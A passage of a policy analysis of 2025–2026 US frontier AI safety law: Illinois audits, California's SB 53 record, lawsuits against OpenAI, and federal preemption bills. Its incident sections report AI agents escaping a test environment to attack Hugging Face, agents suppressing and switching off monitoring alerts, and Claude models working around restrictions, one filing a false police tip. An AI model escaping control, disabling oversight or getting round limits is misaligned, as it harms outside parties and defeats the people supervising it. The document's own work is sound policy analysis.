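DLA Piper (2026) considers the Illinois, New York and California laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also made two smaller additions, stronger internal reporting channels for employees and a ban on local regulation of AI. The ban is broader than SB 53's, so it could prevent Chicago from regulating uses of AI unrelated to frontier models.

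Most of the law's provisions apply from January 2027, but Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the framework and audit requirements start in January 2028. Delaying the framework requirement makes little practical difference, since the same companies must already publish frameworks in California. Delaying the audits gives auditors time to develop methods, but it also means nobody will know whether the audits work until 2028 at the earliest.

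### What an audit can find out

An Illinois auditor checks compliance with the act, including whether the company followed its own framework. For example, a framework might commit a company to testing each model's knowledge of biological weapons with 50 questions, and to adding safeguards if the model answers more than 40 correctly. Unlike a reader of the published report, the auditor can find out whether the company ran the test on the version it released, recorded the score honestly, and had any required safeguards in place on the day of release.

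The auditor does not decide whether 50 questions are enough or whether a model that scores 39 is safe, and the act does not require the auditor to test the model independently. A clean audit would therefore show that the company had kept its word, but readers could easily mistake it for a certificate of safety. Newsom's warning about "a false sense of security", which he directed at SB 1047, applies better to this kind of audit.

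The scope of a compliance audit depends on the law behind it. New York's 3 June text would also have limited auditors to checking compliance, but its rules included a duty to install safeguards and a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk, so an auditor would have had to judge the remaining danger. The auditor would also have assessed whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority, and the lead auditor would have signed the results personally.

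| Law or proposal | Start of audits | What outsiders would check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 2026 | Compliance, including reasonable care | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, 3 June 2025 text | When the act took effect | Compliance, including the release ban | Probably dropped before the vote |
| SB 53, July 2025 text | 2030 | Whether the company had followed its protocol, and which passages were too vague to judge | Cut in September 2025 |
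| Illinois SB 315 | 2028 | Substantial compliance, including with the company's own framework | Law |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Safety risks of AI systems | Law |
| California recommendations, November 2026 | Not set | Compliance with standards set by the state | Awaiting legislation |

A compliance audit may also encourage vaguer promises, because companies will not want an auditor to check precise ones. California's July 2025 text required auditors to list unclear passages, which would at least have embarrassed a company that used them to avoid scrutiny.

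In Illinois, developers hire their own auditors. Despite the law's rules on independence, an auditor who wants the contract renewed still has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they can point to detailed standards when a client complains, while AI auditors have few such standards.

New York already plans to charge developers for the cost of supervising them. It could fund audits the same way and choose the auditors itself, but it would have to find people who understand frontier models and do not depend on the laboratories for work. In October 2026, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits while lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do.

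The shortage of qualified auditors is a fair argument for introducing audits slowly, but a weaker one for not requiring them at all. The Illinois law creates the guaranteed demand for audits that the California committee wanted, though only from a few very rich companies. It also gives outside auditors regular access to documents that the public, and in California even the state, cannot read in full.

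### California comes back to outside checks

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to build the AI auditing profession. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess AI models for safety risks. The Government Operations Agency will set requirements for their expertise, methods and independence, and will convene working groups on safety standards. AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports.

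Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an outside assessor. In its announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813's framework voluntary but also presents the law as carrying out a main recommendation of Newsom's expert group. The group had wanted outside checks, which SB 813 only makes easier to obtain. Careful companies may volunteer for an assessment, but the public most needs outside assessments of the companies that would refuse them.

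Newsom moved towards compulsion within weeks. On 18 September he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited people apparently trying to use AI to make biological weapons and AI agents hacking companies, in some cases undetected for months. It told the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for work on the auditor registry. If the agency meets these dates, California will have a list of qualified auditors just before developers need them in Illinois.

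The order also gave the agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. It asked whether the state should require:

- large developers to have verification organisations working inside their laboratories;
- independent checks of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- reports on a wider range of incidents in which developers lose control of their models.

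Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that Newsom's executive order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. His veto message had not objected to the bill's audits, so he could return to them without openly contradicting his earlier reasons. However, an executive order cannot impose such duties on private companies, and this one instructed only state agencies.

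The agency released its recommendations on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Four outside experts advised on them: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

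Their report asks the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Newsom's September order had suggested letting verification organisations decide which standards were adequate. Having the state set the standards is the more important change, because it would let an auditor fail a company whose own rules were too weak.

The report recommends that the state have the power to order a company to shut down a model immediately in an emergency, and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047 gave no agency the power to stop a model without going to court, and it had no provision limiting self-improvement. Newsom is now promoting stronger state powers than those in the bill he vetoed in 2024.

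A shutdown order would work best on a model that runs only on the developer's computers. It could not recall published or stolen weights, so the state would still have to rely on security and on decisions made before release. Even a company that shows it can turn off its servers cannot easily show that no copy is running elsewhere.

Newsom's office published a collection of reactions the next day, all favourable. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the report but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verification organisations. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, welcomed a proposal to cover companies that invest heavily in AI research, whatever their revenue. The proposal would close the gap in SB 53's revenue test.

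Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the report's strengths included evaluators working inside the laboratories and state power to set minimum standards. In 2025 Woodside had defended disclosure as a way to gather evidence for stricter rules. A year of incidents appears to have provided that evidence sooner than the new law's reports could have.

AVERI wanted Newsom to act before he leaves office in January 2027, either by calling a special session of the legislature or by using his existing powers. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start in January with legislation on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. He said that trust in AI would come from "verification, not pinky promises". It is not yet clear how much the companies that supported a compliance audit in Illinois will accept when the state writes the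 standards.

### Why Illinois got audits and New York got less

Legislators in both states were willing to regulate, and the difference came from the governors. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than Illinois ever did, then voted almost unanimously for the weaker version after Hochul made it a condition of signing. In Illinois, the House vote was unanimous and five senators voted no.

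The governors' formal powers do not explain it either. New York has chapter amendments, and an Illinois governor can return a bill with specific recommendations for change through an amendatory veto. Pritzker could have used that veto to remove the audits but chose not to.

The bill Hochul was considering contained a release ban that no other state had enacted, penalties ten times as high as California's, and a legal standard that courts would have had to work out. Pritzker's bill contained rules that the largest developers were already following elsewhere, fines that matched New York's, and one new duty that did not require any company to change its models. New York's experience is better evidence of governors' reluctance to impose a safety duty than of their attitude to audits, especially if the sponsors removed the audit before either house voted.

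Timing probably mattered as well. In December 2025 Hochul mainly wanted to bring New York into line with California, which had just rejected audits. By May 2026 the two states shared definitions and the companies had published their frameworks, so Illinois could add an audit without requiring anyone to learn a new system. Cooley presents the Illinois law as the next step from disclosure to verification.

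The support of OpenAI and Anthropic removed the argument that an audit would be unworkable. Both companies could expect to pass one, since they would write the frameworks that the auditor checks. An audit may also have seemed less burdensome than the bills Illinois legislators were considering to make developers liable for harm. The Senate sent OpenAI's preferred liability shield back to committee on 22 May, days before SB 315 passed, but the timing alone does not prove that anyone traded one for the other.

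Starting the audits in 2028 made agreement even easier. Pritzker and the legislature could immediately claim credit for the country's first mandatory audits, while the companies would not have to pay for them for another year and a half. The companies may never have to pay if Congress overrides state AI laws before then.

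## How the disclosure laws have worked since January 2026

Only California's law has a record to examine. SB 53's disclosure duties took effect on 1 January 2026, while New York's and most of Illinois's begin a year later. Even in California, much of the evidence is not public, because developers send incident reports and summaries on internal use to the state in confidence. Public information about the first year comes mostly from companies' voluntary statements, outside researchers and a lawsuit.

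### Who the law covers

In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers, and only one of them, OpenAI, had enough revenue to count as large. Other companies may have trained models with more than 10^26 operations without disclosing it. SB 53 does not require developers to register, so a company that keeps its computing figures private can decide for itself whether the act applies, and outsiders have little basis for disagreeing.

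Anthropic was not on LawAI's list, but it behaves as a covered company. It has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) points out that the framework's rules on revision repeat SB 53's almost word for word. OpenAI has said it is "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." So at least two large American developers accept that they have duties under the act. The San Francisco Public Press expected the act to cover five companies. That number may grow in January 2027, because the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year.

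### Frameworks that change

Safety frameworks existed before SB 53. Twelve developers, including Naver of South Korea, each published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety. SB 53 made such documents binding on the large frontier developers among them.

Researchers have mostly judged these documents one version at a time. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies against 65 criteria, in what Zhu considers the most thorough assessment so far. A low score does not show that a company broke SB 53, because the law sets no minimum quality for a framework. A score also goes out of date when the company edits its framework.

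Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, therefore studied the edits, collecting every retrievable public version of the twelve developers' frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their changes. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

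Suppose Larkmoor, the invented developer, promised that outside testers would try to break a model's safeguards before each release, then changed "outside testers" to "internal or outside testers". If its changelog mentioned only "updates to safeguard testing", a reader would learn that something had changed but not that the promise was weaker. Zhu counts such a change as undisclosed on a strict test and partly disclosed on a lenient one.

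Companies failed to disclose 64 percent of material changes on the strict test and 30 percent on the lenient test. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment undisclosed, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. The same pattern held in seven of the eight pairs where Zhu could compare the two rates.

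These figures do not measure compliance with SB 53, since the collection includes revisions made before the law took effect. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries individually, and no other person coded them independently. Repeated runs of the model agreed closely, but they could all contain the same mistake. Weakening a commitment may also be sensible, for instance if a company drops a test that turned out to be useless.

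Still, the study identifies a weakness in the statute. A company must justify any "material modification" of its framework, but the act doesn't define the term or require a list of what changed. A company could give an honest but general reason for a revision, and readers would have to compare two long documents to find a dropped promise. Zhu would require companies to list each change.

Anthropic publishes a fully marked-up copy of each revision to its main voluntary safety policy. xAI published no explanation for four revisions. Changes to Anthropic's compliance framework are harder to track than changes to its voluntary policy. The framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has removed the first three from the site that hosted them, so nobody can check the changelog against them. SB 53 does not require companies to keep old versions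 online. New York might be able to fix this without new legislation, because its office can write rules.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

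OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs together with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the wording did not look ambiguous.

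The dispute is partly about what the sentence in the framework means. OpenAI could easily have avoided this question, because SB 53 would have let it amend the framework and publish a justification. Instead it explained its reading in a different document, at the moment when that reading mattered. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, even if it really was unclear. This seems right as good practice, but it doesn't prove a violation. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they also hesitate to fine a company for breaking a rule whose meaning is uncertain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper, had already noted that what counts as a violation of SB 53 "remains legally unclear".

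The dispute is also partly factual. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An outside auditor could have examined the tests, but SB 53 does not provide for one.

California's attorney general could have investigated, and may have done so. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The public would therefore learn of an investigation only if the state announced it or sued.

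Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. Because of the law, the group's complaint could allege an offence punishable by a fine. Before 2026 it could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a voluntary promise.

### Two incidents below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. California officials concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener thinks Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law over SB 1047.

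A second case that month was much smaller. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026) covered the case.

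SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Attack on Hugging Face | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, model weights that causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt | Nobody touched the weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No harm on that scale |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | Anthropic arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
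| Deceiving the developer to defeat its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable | The tip deceived the police, not Anthropic |

SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report the false tip, even if Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, is large enough for the law to apply. The tip clearly falls outside the first three kinds of incident. The fourth is less clear, because a model that works around a restriction is defeating a control. But that kind covers only deception aimed at the developer, and a false tip on a police website is weak evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe.

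The outcome depended partly on luck. If detectives had believed the tip and somebody had been hurt during an arrest, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury, even though the model's behaviour would have been the same. The expert group's proposal to collect near misses would have avoided this problem.

The state's conclusion about Hugging Face is more debatable. SB 53 excludes deception during a test only if the test was "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not their willingness to evade its own controls. Seven hundred agents breaking out to attack another company could reasonably count as evidence of higher catastrophic risk. The state's best answer is that exploiting a software flaw is not the same as deceiving the developer.

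In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If an agent did this by deception and the risk was serious enough, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI sent a report, because the reports are confidential and the state's yearly summary won't name companies.

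The reporting deadline would not have helped the Philadelphia police either. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, but SB 53 sets no deadline for discovery, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report than a careful one. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face.

### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Iowa has no frontier AI law, but a joint letter of 4 August on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) had already accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that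 its test environment was isolated.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment after assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

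The older laws suit the state's purpose better than SB 53 because they do not depend on a catastrophic risk and they allow court orders, while SB 53 provides only for fines. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state base a claim on the breach of another statute, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

The older penalties are small by comparison. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. The state's other demands matter more than the fines: it has asked the court to make OpenAI repay money it obtained improperly, surrender profits from the alleged practices and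 change how it works.

In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may be based on different definitions, and OpenAI has not yet had to answer the allegation in court.

OpenAI may not have broken any reporting rule by not disclosing the rest, since incidents that hurt nobody are mostly exempt. But a statement that misrepresented how often its models escaped could be unlawful. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. His point about the industry is fair, as Anthropic's October disclosure confirms, but it does not explain the difference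 between 27 and 80.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic has given outsiders more access than SB 53 requires, so they have a rare chance to check a developer's account against its internal evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026 and concluded that it understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

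In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. If models help to build their successors, developers and regulators have less time to prepare for each new ability.

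SB 53 would probably not treat the August report as a violation. Its ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risks, and faster research is not itself one of them. The ban also exempts reasonable claims made in good faith, and METR's finding that the report understated the acceleration does not mean that Anthropic intended to mislead anyone. The law does little about honest reports that are too optimistic.

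Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, since publishing methods for faster research could make the risk worse, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. METR had seen the evidence and could judge the reason, while readers have to trust METR. SB 53 does not require companies to show redacted material to anyone outside the company.

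On 10 November, five days after the assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. SB 53 makes such a threshold enforceable only if the company includes it in the framework it publishes under the act. Companies that sell shares to the public are also liable for misleading investors, so securities law may have given Anthropic a stronger reason to be careful than SB 53 did.

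Felix Moses, in a personal survey of the field, argues that developers' risk reports "consistently" underestimate threats and leave out important information (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic cases support this criticism but do not show that it holds for every developer. In both cases, the correction came from someone with access to internal records. The state got access through a subpoena after an attack, and METR got it because Anthropic agreed.

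### Whether the law produces evidence

In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November 2026, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues defend SB 53's approach. They argue that the law eases the evidence dilemma because companies that hold much of the expertise must disclose what they know, and government bodies can check it. They also argue that early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports will shape the system for years.

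The paper identifies three gaps, and the year's events illustrate each one. It calls for a stronger system of outside evaluation, which might have settled whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It calls for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents, which SB 53 did not guarantee even for the attack on Hugging Face. It also calls for a response to recursive self-improvement, the prospect that makes METR's estimate of faster research important.

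Ziosi and colleagues are more persuasive about trust than about verification, because the legislature cut the audits from SB 53. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services also has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour after a report. LawAI wants that office and the attorney general to hire specialists who can assess what they receive. Without such specialists, the confidential reports could go unused.

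Michael Chen, one of the paper's writers, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has joined OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group that devised "trust but verify", now works at Anthropic. All three did this work before they moved, but the state and the companies it supervises are recruiting from the same small group of experts, which will make independent checking harder to organise.

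The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reached a similar view of the three states' laws in October. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a strong argument against a law that prescribes particular tests, but a disclosure law also has to specify what companies must disclose, and that part of SB 53 quickly became outdated. Legislators settled the definition of a critical safety incident in September 2025, and ten months later it did not cover an attack by hundreds of escaped agents.

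Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in 2025 that enforcement of SB 53 would depend on tips and press reports. The warning has been fairly accurate. A watchdog group made the Codex allegation after reading public documents, and the victim had to tell OpenAI about the July attack.

The confidential reports may contain evidence that outsiders cannot see, and some may have prompted unannounced action. But most of the evidence that influenced Californian officials in 2026 was already public. In November, when the Governor of California proposed wider incident reporting, his office cited dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

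## Congress and the White House, 2025 to December 2026

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois knew that Congress could override whatever they passed. Republican leaders and the White House tried several times to obtain a federal ban on state AI regulation, which would have ended SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 however well they worked. They had not succeeded by early December 2026, but their attempts turned the state laws into bargaining leverage for safety advocates. Opponents who wanted to remove the laws had to offer the advocates something in exchange, and their offers grew over time.

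### The moratorium and the task force

In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to their budget package. This first proposal included no federal rules to replace the state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models and systems, while exempting laws that promoted AI. Its backers offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the package.

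That margin overstates senators' support for state regulation. The five-year compromise had already collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and had led the effort for the moratorium, voted to remove it. But the vote did save SB 53, because the moratorium would have kept California from enforcing the disclosure duties that Wiener added to the bill a week later.

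President Trump then pressed Republicans to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill, but they dropped that plan too, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial". Forbes described a $150 million lobbying fight over the states' powers, with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) among the dominant groups on the states' side.

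After failing twice in Congress, Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal statute. Congress had passed no frontier AI statute that SB 53 could conflict with. A free speech claim might have had a better chance, because a disclosure law, unlike a simple duty of care, requires companies to publish information.

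Despite the threat, Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Pritzker signed SB 315 the following July. SB 53 was also still law that month, when the sponsors of a federal bill listed it among the laws they wanted to displace.

Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Under the proposal, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. All three frontier laws regulate developers, so the proposal would have preempted them.

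### The Great American AI Act

The administration's attitude to AI risk changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking skills. In early June the White House ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models for such skills before release. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join a preemption bill. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to join, and wrote that Mythos had motivated her, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

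On 4 June the two published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a frontier AI framework covering the same subjects that California requires. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, found some provisions "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53.

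The draft also went further than any state law:

- An event could count as a critical safety incident even if it hurt nobody. Developers would have reported incidents within 15 days to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- Separate accidents could add up to a catastrophe, because the draft dropped the condition that the harm come from a single incident.
- The Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for frameworks. Bullock points to xAI's as one that satisfies SB 53 while describing the company's practices only in cursory terms.
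- Every six months, a federally licensed outside body would have checked the largest developers' compliance and judged whether their precautions were adequate. Illinois's auditors will do only the first.

The federal draft would have allowed fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation lasted. Larkmoor, the invented developer, could have owed $60 million if it had broken its framework in April and left the breach uncorrected for 60 days, compared with $1 million in California. Future of Privacy Forum suggests that federal fines might be lighter than state fines in some cases, because the state laws do not clearly rule out several fines in one day.

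In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

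Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it too weak to justify the loss of state powers. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said, adding that the states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. The draft was stronger on catastrophic risk than anything the states had enacted, so his complaint was mostly about breadth. The draft offered parents' groups nothing and put some of the laws they supported in doubt.

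The extent of the doubt depends on how judges would have read "specifically regulating". Bullock expected them to consider what a law does as well as what it says. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only Congress could do. By the same reasoning, a child safety rule for chatbots might count as a rule about development if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thought a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be preempted.

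The bigger loss would have been state laws not yet written. Bullock expects AI risks to become harder to deny, and state laws that were unrealistic in 2026 to become possible during the three years in which the draft would have blocked them. Brad Carson, ARI's president, put it more sharply, saying that the bill took "the current floor on state AI legislation" and made it a federal ceiling. ARI was already running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state.

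Bullock found two other faults in the draft. It did not clearly require a developer to act if an outside body found its precautions inadequate. Its whistleblower section protected only reports of violations of federal law, which leaves out the legal but dangerous conduct that S. 1792 would cover. Trahan's office signalled that it might correct both faults.

Bullock judged the draft the best federal plan anyone had introduced, but harmful on balance because of its preemption clause. Bullock also expected opposition from both parties.

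With no federal statute in place, the administration used export controls on 12 June, eight days after the draft appeared, to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock argues that officials had to improvise with powers never designed for AI and that the company had no due process, but does not say whether the decision was right. This is a good reason for developers to want a federal law, and a better one than the cost of complying with three nearly identical state laws.

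### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, the frontier part of the draft became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced on 23 July. The public had learned that week that OpenAI agents had escaped. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

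The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts "loss of control" of a frontier model and unauthorised access to model weights as critical safety incidents, even if no one is killed or injured. These definitions are close to those that California's legislature removed in September 2025. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the reporting deadline also fell from 15 days to 72 hours, and welcomes both this change and the bill's public register of developers.

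The bill defines a large developer as a company that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. This definition covers heavily funded laboratories whose sales fall below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Large developers must publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and hire an auditor every year to check compliance. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also let a licensed verification organisation judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

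Larkmoor would probably be exempt from that last requirement. Its annual revenue of $2 billion might be high enough for the requirement to apply, but it is unlikely to have spent $10 billion in three years. An auditor would therefore check whether Larkmoor had kept its promises, but no outsider would have to assess whether its safeguards were good enough. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, although dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

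The strongest new power is the emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and renewals would require new findings. The developer could demand a hearing and later challenge a final order in court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed as too strict, would have required California's attorney general to go to a judge first, so the federal bill, which had Republican sponsors, went further on this point.

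The bill would also bar any federal official from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe except through this procedure, which would make a repeat of the Fable 5 order harder.

Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would risk judging a model that might kill thousands of people if they had no legal protection. But this immunity is so broad that the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence.

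The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause to cover only disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, and only where these concern catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate how businesses use AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, then changed its position. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, attributes the change to the narrower clause.

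The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft's, but it has no end date, while the June draft's preemption would have ended after three years. It would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which the sponsors' summary names as its targets, because those laws deal with disclosure, audits and incidents. The clause does not list state laws that simply forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models. It would therefore seem to displace the laws that governors signed while leaving room for the kind that Newsom vetoed, though a court might still find that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme. The clause would directly conflict with California's November proposal for compulsory independent testing.

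The FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protections. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since.

### After the summer's incidents

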